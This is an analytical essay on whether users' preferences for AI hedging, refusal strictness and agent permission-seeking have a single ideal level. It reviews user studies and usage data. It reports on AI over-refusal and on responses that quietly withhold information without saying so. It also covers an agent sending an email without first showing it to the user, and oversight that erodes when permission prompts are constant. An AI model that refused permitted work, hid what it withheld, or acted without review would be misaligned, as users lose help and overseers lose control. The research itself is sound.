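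The same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people gives some reason to doubt that confident errors make people as angry as the interviewees expected. Participants judged an AI's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, most of which came with some indication of the AI's confidence or its sources. These indicators slightly changed how people saw the AI at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. If the interviewees were right, the stated confidence should have mattered more after people learned that an answer was wrong. Perhaps people imagining an error overestimate how much the wording will bother them, and mostly care that the answer was wrong.

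A person could still have a stable preference about hedging if it were for a cutoff rather than an amount. Ana might want a warning whenever an answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. That could mean three hedges in one conversation and none in the next. She would have to keep adjusting a slider that set the share of answers hedged, but she could leave a slider for the cutoff in place, provided the AI could estimate its chances of error.

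### A peak in the middle, or at the end?

The most direct evidence for a moderate ideal is a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, in which 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from hints, with simulated advice from an AI. The advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, with phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the version people liked best was not the one that helped them most.

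The medium version, however, was plain text with no hedges or assurances. This favorite is in the middle of a scale from "I'm sure" to "It could be," but at the bottom of a scale from no hedging to a lot of it, which doesn't include the "I'm sure" version. People may also have disliked any added phrase, whatever level of confidence it conveyed, because it makes the advice longer and draws attention to the AI.

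Each participant saw only one of the three versions, so the results are averages over different people. The middle version could have come out best even if every participant's favorite was at one end or the other. The theory also predicts that people should want more hedging from a less accurate AI. Xu and colleagues saw no such shift in which version was best, but with only three versions a small shift would be hard to detect.

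Research on other kinds of information suggests a different pattern. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people who were told that public health evidence was strong reacted much like people who were told nothing about its quality. People who were told that it was weak or uncertain trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. On average, there was no sign that strong assurances reduced trust.

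Averages can also hide an effect completely when opposite reactions cancel out. Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, showed Americans a news article about a discovery in neurogenomics, the study of how genes affect the brain. Some versions presented the finding as certain and others as uncertain. Disclosing the uncertainty had no overall effect, because readers who like to hear about uncertainty reacted differently from readers who don't.

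Readers also saw researchers as more objective when the researchers disclosed the uncertainty themselves, according to Torres Vera in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*. In Kim and colleagues' study, hedging with "I'm not sure" made people want to use the AI less, but it didn't significantly lower their belief that the AI was trustworthy. People can respect a source for admitting doubt and still prefer one that gives them a firm answer.

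### Too few levels to find a peak

None of these experiments could show whether a person's liking for hedging has a single peak. To test that, each person must compare at least three levels, because any preference between two levels has a single peak. Kim and colleagues compared no hedges with hedges on half the answers, and Ratcliff and Wicke compared two versions of an article. Xu and colleagues tested three levels, but no participant compared them.

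Researchers have used finer scales to study other reactions. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which people's confidence in an AI's answer rose with each of three levels of stated confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after each of more than two dozen phrases. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's," 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's," 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's." All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 judgments per phrase, so small gaps between phrases mean little.

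That is enough levels to show a peak, but relying on an answer is different from liking it. A user who takes words at face value will rely more on "I am certain" than on "maybe," even if they dislike constant certainty.

Material for a proper test already exists. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had an AI write the same answer at several levels of confidence, with ten wordings for each, and had people annotate them. At the last of the scale's five levels, the AI declines to answer, which removes the information as well as the confidence. A researcher would have to leave that level out or replace it.

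Stated confidence must also mean the same thing to everyone. Warren and colleagues' interviewees differed on whether a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of the answer came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. Two people who both prefer "80% confident" may therefore want different things.

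A better test would keep the wording of the hedges fixed and vary the cutoff, meaning how likely a claim must be to be wrong before it gets a hedge. Each person would see the same answers five times, with cutoffs of 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and rank the five versions. The researchers would then reveal which claims were wrong and ask for a second ranking. If most people's rankings had a single peak both times but the peak moved toward more hedging, those people would have one ideal cutoff before seeing the errors and a different one after, and developers would have to decide which to use.

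## How strict do people want refusals to be, and does it depend on the topic?

When an AI answers a request it should have refused, it often harms someone other than the user, whereas a wrong answer given without hedging usually harms the user who believed it. People may therefore want one level of strictness for their own requests and another for everyone's, so it matters which of the two a study asks about.

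### Five responses, from refusal to full help

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate five kinds of response from an AI:

- Flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- Refusal with an explanation.
- Redirection, which declines the request but offers help with a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
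- Full compliance.

When participants rated how far each response complied with the request, their average ratings put the five in this order.

The requests covered four safety categories: dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone who asked how to light a fire without matches, for example, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. Each participant rated eight responses, two per category, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings.

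The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, worked out from the study's regression results.

| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |

As requesters, participants on average liked full compliance best, the most permissive end of the scale, whatever the motive. The theory predicts this for anyone who minds refusals and bears none of the harm.

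Partial compliance came second. Compared with full compliance, a flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11, less than half as much.

On average, participants in the table were less dissatisfied with a flat refusal when they were playing someone with a harmful motive than when they were playing someone with a harmless one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that refusals bother people with harmful motives more, but their regression can't support this. They try to separate the effects of the response, the motive and whether the AI refused the right people, but the first two together determine the third. The averages don't depend on that separation.

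The requests themselves were innocuous, which limits what the study can show about strictness. One participant might ask about the benefits of a balanced diet in order to write a misleading advertisement, and another might ask about high-return investments in order to run a Ponzi scheme. The researchers also screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so even full compliance with the second request provided only ordinary investment information.

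This may be why full compliance also got the highest ratings for ethical appropriateness. Even with harmful motives, participants gave it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for partial compliance and 4.1 for flat refusal. They might have judged differently if they had watched the AI help someone commit a crime. They were also playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in it.

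The study can't show how many individuals have a single peak, because each participant saw each kind of refusal only once, always in a different safety category. Nobody compared all five responses to the same request. The study also doesn't show whether the preferred response depends on the category. Average ratings of ethical appropriateness differed by at most 0.29 points between categories, but those averages combine all five responses.

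### When the request is real

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how people judged answers to requests they had written themselves. The data were 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two AI models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary answers, these refusals won only 4% of the time.

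Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. So real users, like Zheng and colleagues' participants, usually preferred unrestricted answers to limited ones, and limited answers to refusals.

An automatic filter from OpenAI sorted the refused requests by topic.

| Topic of the refused request | Number of refusals | Refusal won | Refusal lost | Tie |
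|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Sexual content | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals lost more often than they won on every topic, but they won about three times as often on hate and illegal activity as on violence and sexual content. Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful.

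That may be right, but the figures also include comparisons where both models refused, and a win there doesn't show that anyone preferred a refusal to an answer. Both models probably refused more often when the request was illegal, which would help explain why half of those comparisons ended in a tie. The figure for hate rests on about seven wins. Different visitors also asked about different topics, so even a real gap between topics might come from differences between people.

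### What people say an AI should refuse

Surveys that ask about rules for AI in general get stricter answers. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), 63.3% of respondents wanted limits on AI's ability to generate specific content. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, a survey of 33 countries found that fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag.

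The same survey shows that answers can depend a lot on whether the question names a topic. The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank behind it, reports that majorities in all 33 countries supported free speech in general. But Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025), in *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, found that support was lower and more divided for particular kinds of statement, such as those offensive to minorities or to the respondent's own religion. These questions were about human speech, but if people think about AI the same way, someone could choose a permissive level on a "strictness" slider and still want the AI to refuse on most of the sensitive topics a survey might name.

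After the 480 participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had rated the responses, they ticked which of the four safety categories chatbots should refuse, and their tolerance varied by category. People can consistently endorse these refusals despite having been happiest with full compliance, because the question described much worse requests than those in the rating task. Its definition of a privacy violation included asking for somebody's address or Social Security number, whereas one of the privacy requests in the rating task was about how to check someone's academic achievements.

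OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses using the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

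The topic therefore affects how well a single rulebook matches people's preferences. But the strictness any one person wants may not change with the topic. The Model Spec is stricter on some topics than others, so a person who wanted the same strictness everywhere would agree with it on some topics and disagree on others. A mismatch with the Model Spec also doesn't show whether people wanted the AI to be stricter or more lenient.

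### One person across several topics

The usual survey percentages don't separate differences between people from differences between topics. Suppose 100 people say whether an AI should refuse crude jokes and whether it should refuse questions about drugs, and 50 say yes to each. If the same 50 people said yes both times, nobody's view depends on the topic. If the 50 who said yes to refusing crude jokes all said no to refusing questions about drugs, everybody's view depends on the topic.

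Percentages that differ between topics are more informative, provided the same people answered both questions. If 80 of the 100 wanted the AI to refuse one kind of request and 50 wanted it to refuse the other, between 30 and 70 people answered the two questions differently.

Even common disagreement on a single topic can't show how strict people want refusals to be or whether that depends on the topic. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases. But a one-point difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, and three people choosing ratings at random would disagree 96% of the time. Participants rated qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, not how strict the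 AI should have been.

OpenAI has published its participants' rankings, which could support a better test because each person ranked responses to several prompts. Independent raters could order the four responses to each prompt from strictest to most permissive and drop the prompts whose responses have no clear order. A researcher could then apply the ranking test. Someone who ranks at random has less than a 1% chance of passing on at least 10 of 15 prompts.

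The next step would be to see where each person's favorite response falls on the scale. If Ana's favorites are consistently stricter for political prompts than for sexual ones, and differ less between two prompts on the same topic, her ideal level depends on the topic. Without the comparison within a topic, ordinary differences between prompts could be mistaken for an effect of the topic.

### The requester and the citizen

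Ana can want different levels of strictness as a requester and as a citizen without changing her mind about anything. Suppose 1,000 people, including Ana, ask an AI the same question about pesticides, and ten of them intend to hurt someone. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Response | Value to each harmless user | Harm done by each harmful user | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 1,000 | −100 |
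| General answer | 6 | 100 | 4,940 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana knows that she is harmless, so as a requester she ranks the responses by their value to her: full answer, general answer, refusal. As a citizen choosing one rule for all 1,000 people, she ranks them general answer, refusal, full answer. She has two single-peaked preferences with peaks at different levels, rather than one double-peaked preference. A survey that mixed the two kinds of question could make someone with two consistent views look undecided.

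The topic can change which answer Ana prefers as a citizen without changing which one she prefers as a requester. If the question were about a milder pesticide and each harmful user did a fifth as much damage, the totals would be 7,900 for a full answer, 5,740 for a general one and 0 for a refusal. Ana would now want a full answer as a citizen, as she already did as a requester.

This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. In Pasch's data, refusals lost more often than they won on every topic, while people asked about rules distinguish between kinds of content. But no study here asked the same people about the same requests from both points of view, so the explanation is untested.

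OpenAI's participants judged responses to a hypothetical user, so they had no request of their own at stake, but they also didn't have to consider what would happen if the AI treated everyone the same way. OpenAI notes that they could judge erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on the AI. In its internal review, the company also considered dangers that a single conversation doesn't reveal, such as mass political persuasion.

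Users' ratings of their own conversations reflect what people want when they are making the request. If a developer trains an AI on these ratings and then describes the result as the level of strictness the public wants, it may be wrong about the ideal level for most of those people, even if every rating was sincere.

### Is refusal one scale?

People can react very differently to two refusals that are equally strict, in the sense that both hold back everything. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial, none of which gave users what they had asked for: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. People found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and they generally appreciated the diverting style.

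The reason an AI gives for refusing may also matter. In Pasch's data, refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live prices, won 16% of the time, twice as often as ethical refusals. But users had asked for different things in the two cases, so the difference may not be due to the reason alone.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate three aspects of a response: how much of the request the AI carries out, what reason it gives for stopping, and how it words the refusal. Only the first has an obvious order from strict to permissive. The AI can cite lack of ability, company policy or ethics, or give no reason, and these options can't be ranked by strictness.

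Zheng and colleagues' five responses vary in all three aspects, which affects whether the ratings appear to have a single peak.

| Response | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.72 |
| Explanation | 2.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.35 |

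Helpfulness rises at every step, but appropriateness and transparency both dip at redirection. Swapping explanation and redirection removes those dips but creates one in helpfulness. An explanation gives the user a reason and a redirection gives some help, so neither is simply a milder version of the other.

People's preferences about refusals may not fit on a single scale from lenient to strict. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's participants rated criteria for what a response should do or avoid, from −10 to 10. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria with positive ratings included stating a clear moral objection, keeping a neutral and non-judgmental tone, and warning the manager about the legal risks. Complying within the law got a negative rating. Different people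 may have favored the objection and the neutral tone, but neither criterion specifies how much the AI should help.

A cleaner test would offer the same explanation and the same alternative help with every limited answer, and vary only how much detail the AI withholds. Researchers would also have to create partly compliant answers for the test, because AI models rarely produce them. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models, which complied fully 17% of the time and partially only 4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score. Data from ordinary use will therefore consist mostly of comparisons between full compliance and full refusal.

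The partial answers would also have to make clear what they leave out. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was withheld, yet participants rated them slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation (4.41 against 4.25). Participants did notice that the partial answers complied less than full ones. They might have liked them less if they had known the vagueness was intentional.

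How an AI refuses can also change how often a person wants it to refuse. In the earlier model of strictness, the best threshold falls when wrong refusals matter less, so the AI should step in more often. In Zheng and colleagues' data, partial compliance reduced satisfaction only 41% as much as a flat refusal did. If a wrong refusal in the earlier example did 41% as much damage, and missed harms stayed equally serious, the best threshold would drop from 5 to about 4.1. This assumes that a partial answer prevents harm as well as a flat refusal does, which won't always be true. Where it is true, someone who dislikes strict AI may actually dislike flat refusals, and might choose a stricter setting if the AI gave useful partial answers instead.

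## How often do people want an AI agent to ask before acting?

An AI agent, which can send emails, edit files or spend money for its user, can be cautious by asking before it acts as well as by refusing. The permission-seeking scale runs from asking before every step to never asking. Constant questions use up the time the agent was supposed to save, while an agent that never asks may do something its user can't undo. An ideal level in the middle therefore seems likely.

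### An agent that posts for its user

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of permission-seeking. An agent spoke for each of the 450 participants in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had first supplied real personal information, including some they didn't want the others in the chat to know. For a third of participants, the agent asked for approval before every message. For another third, it posted every message except those an automatic check flagged as sensitive, which it held back. For the rest, it posted everything, and they could only watch.

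People whose agent held back only sensitive messages trusted it more than people whose agent always asked (by 0.49 points) and worried less about privacy (by 0.79 points). They also felt more in control, even though they had less. Trust and privacy concern did not differ significantly between people whose agent was fully autonomous and people whose agent always asked.

We would expect this pattern if people had an ideal level of permission-seeking in the middle of the scale, but also if they wanted the agent to ask about some messages and not others. Suppose Ana's agent writes ten messages, two of them sensitive. Checking a sensitive message is worth 5 to her, checking an ordinary one is worth nothing, and each question subtracts 1.

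| When the agent asks | Questions | Value of the checks | Cost of the questions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For the two sensitive messages | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| For two random messages (average) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| For five random messages (average) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| For every message | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ana likes the agent that asks about sensitive messages best and is indifferent between the two extremes, much like the averages in the experiment. But she doesn't prefer a moderate number of questions in general, since two or five random ones are worth no more to her than none. She wants the agent to always ask about sensitive messages and never about ordinary ones, so her ideal for each kind is at an end of the scale. Her preferences have a single peak only if the scale runs from asking about the riskiest messages to asking about all of them.

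A fourth group could separate the two explanations. Its agent would ask as often as the one that held back sensitive messages, but at random moments. If people trusted this agent more than the agents that asked most and least often, they would seem to want a moderate number of questions. If they didn't, what the agent asks about must matter more than how often it asks.

The existing data somewhat favor the second explanation. The advantage of holding back sensitive messages over always asking was bigger when the agent could use all of a participant's information than when it had none. But an agent with more private information also had more to ask about. The automatic check missed 61 sensitive messages out of 2,250, and participants affected by a miss trusted the agent less. Their lower trust may be partly because people with more secrets at stake were more likely to experience a miss and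 less trusting to begin with.

There are other reasons not to read the result as evidence of a middle peak. Each participant experienced only one level, so the experiment can't show how anyone would rank the three. The level of autonomy had no significant overall effect on people's willingness to use the agent, so the result is better evidence about trust than about preference. Participants with the fully autonomous agent also couldn't stop it, and an agent that never asks but has a stop button might have done better.

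### Twenty people, five tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students each use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks covering several kinds of action. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5.

| Task | Wish to be asked first | Trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 |
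| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare three internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which files to submit for a course | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The students' wish to be asked was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. Their average of 4.65 for the email is close to the maximum, so most of them must have an ideal at or near "always ask" for emails. They disagreed more about the other tasks, where the standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.5 points.

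All 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. So users who directly tell an agent to act may still want to review the action first.

Pochampally and colleagues designed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students felt the least need to be asked about it. The researchers suggest that people mainly want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. That is plausible, but the agent only said which files were ready, so the students still decided whether to submit them. If it had uploaded the assignment itself, they might have wanted it to ask first. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways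 at once.

Before the experiment, 64 students answered a survey about how much control they wanted when delegating to automated systems. Only 6% wanted to delegate fully and 5% wanted full manual control, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. The popularity of the middle options may not mean that students want a moderate level of control over each task, because a student with extreme wishes, such as approving every email and no file searches, could also choose "sharing control."

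### Approving every step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of approving every action. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or planning a trip, with an agent built on GPT-3.5. Some participants approved or corrected each action, while others let the agent carry out the whole plan. Some could also edit the plan beforehand.

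Approving each action took more effort and had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the agent. Zhang and colleagues also found that always asking earned no more trust than never asking. Still, 114 of the 124 participants who approved actions changed at least one.

Whether user involvement helped depended on the task. When the agent planned a trip to Japan, it often chose an unsuitable itinerary, and having users approve each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. When it set an alarm, it succeeded 95% of the time on its own, but only 75% of the time when users edited its plan and then let it run. It is therefore sensible for a user to want to be consulted about the trip but not about the alarm. The agent's skill matters too. GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes than current models do, and as agents make fewer mistakes, the best number of questions should fall.

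People may still value having the final say. In an experiment with written scenarios, people were more willing to accept an AI's help if they kept final approval (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation*, as summarized by Li and colleagues in *Why Bother Me Again?*). This is consistent with the finding about effort, because final approval can be one question at the end of a job, whereas approving every action may mean dozens. People reading a scenario also don't have to answer any questions, so they may underestimate how tiresome it would be.

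### What programmers do with permission prompts

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Users may have approved so many requests because most were safe, because they had stopped reading them, or both. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users pay attention when a question gives them a real choice.

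Many users avoided permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the main alternative was a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage, but it took a lot of work to maintain. Some users may therefore have chosen "never ask" because it was the nearest convenient option, even if they would have preferred an occasional question about risky commands.

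People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and found that experienced users were more likely to let Claude Code work without approving each step, but interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have replaced one kind of supervision with another, so measuring only how often the agent asks permission would make them look less cautious than they are.

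One explanation for this change is that users' trust grew and their ideal level moved with it. Anthropic also suggests, in a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit them, because the default required them to approve every action. In that case, their ideal level stayed the same and they took a while to set the agent to it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people what they wanted at several points, not just record their settings.

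Too many questions can also make each one less useful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that people are less likely to catch a dangerous request when an agent asks about everything. Even someone who cares only about safety therefore has a reason to prefer an agent that asks a moderate amount.

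In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. In this mode, an automatic check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Auto mode resembles the level that people trusted most in the group-chat experiment. The new default will make future usage data harder to interpret, because users who never change it will appear to prefer fewer questions.

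### Preferences taken from television

Designers have started to build tests on the assumption that the right amount of permission-seeking depends on the situation. Li and colleagues call theirs MemPABench. It checks whether an agent can learn from its simulated users' reactions how each wants it to behave. One of the features it covers is autonomy, which has three levels:

- Reactive: the agent asks before each draft, change to a record or action that affects others.
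- Self-directed: it drafts and makes routine changes freely, but asks before important changes and anything that affects others.
- Autonomous: it acts first and reports afterward.

The 18 differences between work and private life mentioned earlier cover all 14 features, not just autonomy. The researchers also chose 25 of the 112 settings themselves, some because the television scripts offered no usable evidence. That count of 18 therefore shows how designers model preferences and doesn't measure how many real people want more questions at work than at home.

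MemPABench also gives every wrong choice the same score, however far it is from what the user wants. If a user wants a reactive agent, choosing "self-directed" and choosing "autonomous" both score zero. Someone with a single-peaked preference would much prefer the self-directed agent, because it is closer to reactive.

Settings that depend on the situation may be hard for an agent to learn. The best memory system chose the right level for a feature 59% of the time, compared with 45% for random guessing. When a user wanted different things at work and in private life, it got both right only 14% of the time, less often than with no memory (22%). It often applied what it had learned in one context to the other.

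### After something goes wrong

An unpleasant surprise can change how often a person wants to be asked. Li and colleagues have each simulated user change preferences five times, each time after the agent's behavior causes a problem. In one case, the agent handles three errands in a single reply and a cheap flight goes unbooked, so the user tells it to take one item at a time from then on. The researchers wrote these events in advance, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

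It makes sense to want a question when answering it takes less time than it saves on average, so a sensible person may change their mind as they learn how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose Ana takes 1 minute to answer a question and 60 minutes to repair the damage from a bad email. At first she thinks 1% of the agent's emails will be bad, so asking would save her an average of 0.6 minutes of repairs per email, less than the minute it takes to answer. Then the agent sends an embarrassing email, and she raises her estimate to 5%. Asking would now save her 3 minutes of repairs per email, so she wants to approve every one. She still doesn't want to be asked about file searches, where a mistake wastes only 2 minutes of her time. If the next few hundred emails are fine, her estimate will fall and she will want fewer questions again.

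This assumes Ana catches every bad email the agent asks about. If she caught only 14% of them, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, asking would save her about 0.4 minutes, but she would be better off if the agent didn't ask, even after the bad experience.

The students' ratings fit this account fairly well. They appear to have done the tasks in the order listed, and after the agent sent an email without asking, they did not want to be asked about the remaining tasks any more than they had about the first task. The surprise therefore does not seem to have made them want more questions in general. But nobody had asked them beforehand how they felt about emails, and 15 of the 20 already listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, so many may have wanted to approve emails all along.

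If a person's ideal level depends on recent experience, Ana could rank the same five levels of permission-seeking in March and in September and have a single peak each time, but at different levels.

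## If the ideal level differs by topic, is there still one best overall setting?

Ana may want a warm assistant when she is upset and a brisk one when she is fixing code. Other people seem to be similar. The office workers who set a chatbot's sliders chose more empathy for wellbeing than for coding, and people who are asked what an AI should refuse distinguish between kinds of content. Even when a person's ideal level differs by topic, their preference over one overall setting can still have a single peak. Whether it does depends mostly on how much they mind a setting that is slightly off their ideal compared with one that is far off.

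### Adding up the topics

How much Ana values an overall setting depends on how well its level suits each topic and how often the topic comes up. Let v₁(x) be the value to her of level x on a typical request about the first topic, and w₁ that topic's share of her requests. The value of the overall setting is then

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a sum of this kind to value a whole AI model. They prove that if a person's choices between models meet four standard consistency conditions, that person chooses as if adding up the value of each model's answers, prompt by prompt.

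The sum assumes that Ana's preferences are *separable*, meaning that the level she wants on one topic doesn't depend on the levels she gets on others. This would be false if she found it jarring for an assistant to be warm about her job and cold about her code. An overall setting gives every topic the same level, so such a mismatch matters more for per-topic settings.

There is some evidence that people weigh answers roughly this way. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough to judge each model as a whole. A method based on how much raters said they would pay for each better answer picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method based only on which answer was better. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the first picked the preferred model 92% of the time and the second 33%. The strength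 of a preference clearly mattered, though the payments were hypothetical and people use models for far more than three prompts.

If each topic has a single peak, the total can have a valley only between the lowest and highest ideal levels. Suppose those levels are 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising the setting above 8 or lowering it below 2 makes things worse on every topic.

A scale with few levels leaves little room for two peaks. If Ana's ideals are levels 2 and 3 of a five-level slider, there is no level between them that could suit her less than both. With a three-level control such as ChatGPT's warmth setting, she can have two peaks only if she wants less warmth on some topics and more on others.

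### Four loss curves

Suppose Ana uses her assistant equally for two topics, and her ideal level is 2 for one and 8 for the other. We can describe her preference on each topic with a loss that is zero at her ideal and grows with distance from it. The best overall setting has the smallest average loss. The table shows that average for four ways the loss might grow.

| Loss on each topic | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 | Level 10 |
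|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 34 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 34 |
| Distance | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Square root of distance | 2.12 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 2.12 |
| Bell curve, width 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

With squared distance, a miss of 6 is four times as bad as a miss of 3. Ana would rather have a setting that is somewhat wrong on both topics than one that is very wrong on one, so her preference has a single peak at 5.

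With plain distance, each step from 2 toward 8 gains as much on one topic as it loses on the other. All levels from 2 to 8 are therefore equally good for her, and any level outside that range is worse.

If dissatisfaction grows with the square root of distance, the first step away from an ideal adds the most. Level 5 is badly wrong for both topics, while level 2 is perfect for one and not much worse than level 5 for the other. Her overall preference now has two peaks, at 2 and 8.

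The bell curve gives a loss of 1 − e^(−d²/4.5) at distance d, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all. This again produces two peaks, at almost exactly 2 and 8. This time, Ana would rather have level 0, which is too low for both topics, than level 5.

Whether bell curves produce two peaks depends on their width. Within one width of the ideal, each step away lowers the curve more than the last, and beyond that, each step lowers it less. If both topics come up equally often, the midpoint is therefore a valley when the ideals are more than two widths apart. Here they are four widths apart, so there are two peaks. If the width were 4 instead of 1.5, the same two topics would give a single peak at 5.

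On each topic, all four versions of Ana rank the levels the same way, because each prefers whatever is closer to her ideal. They would all pass the ranking test with identical results. A researcher who has only single-topic rankings therefore can't tell whether a person's preference over one overall setting has one peak. To find out, the researcher needs either a ranking of the overall settings or a measure of how strongly the person feels about each level.

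### When the total has one peak

When the setting is between the two ideal levels, each small increase brings a gain on the topic with the higher ideal and a loss on the topic with the lower ideal. The table shows the gain divided by the loss.

| Loss on each topic | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of distance | 0.45 | 1 | 2.2 |
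| Bell curve, width 1.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 41 |

If the ratio falls steadily as the level rises, raising the level helps at first and hurts after some point, so there is one peak. If the ratio is rising when it passes 1, raising the level hurts before that point and helps after it, so the point is a valley. When one topic gets more use than the other, the threshold is a number other than 1, but the reasoning is the same.

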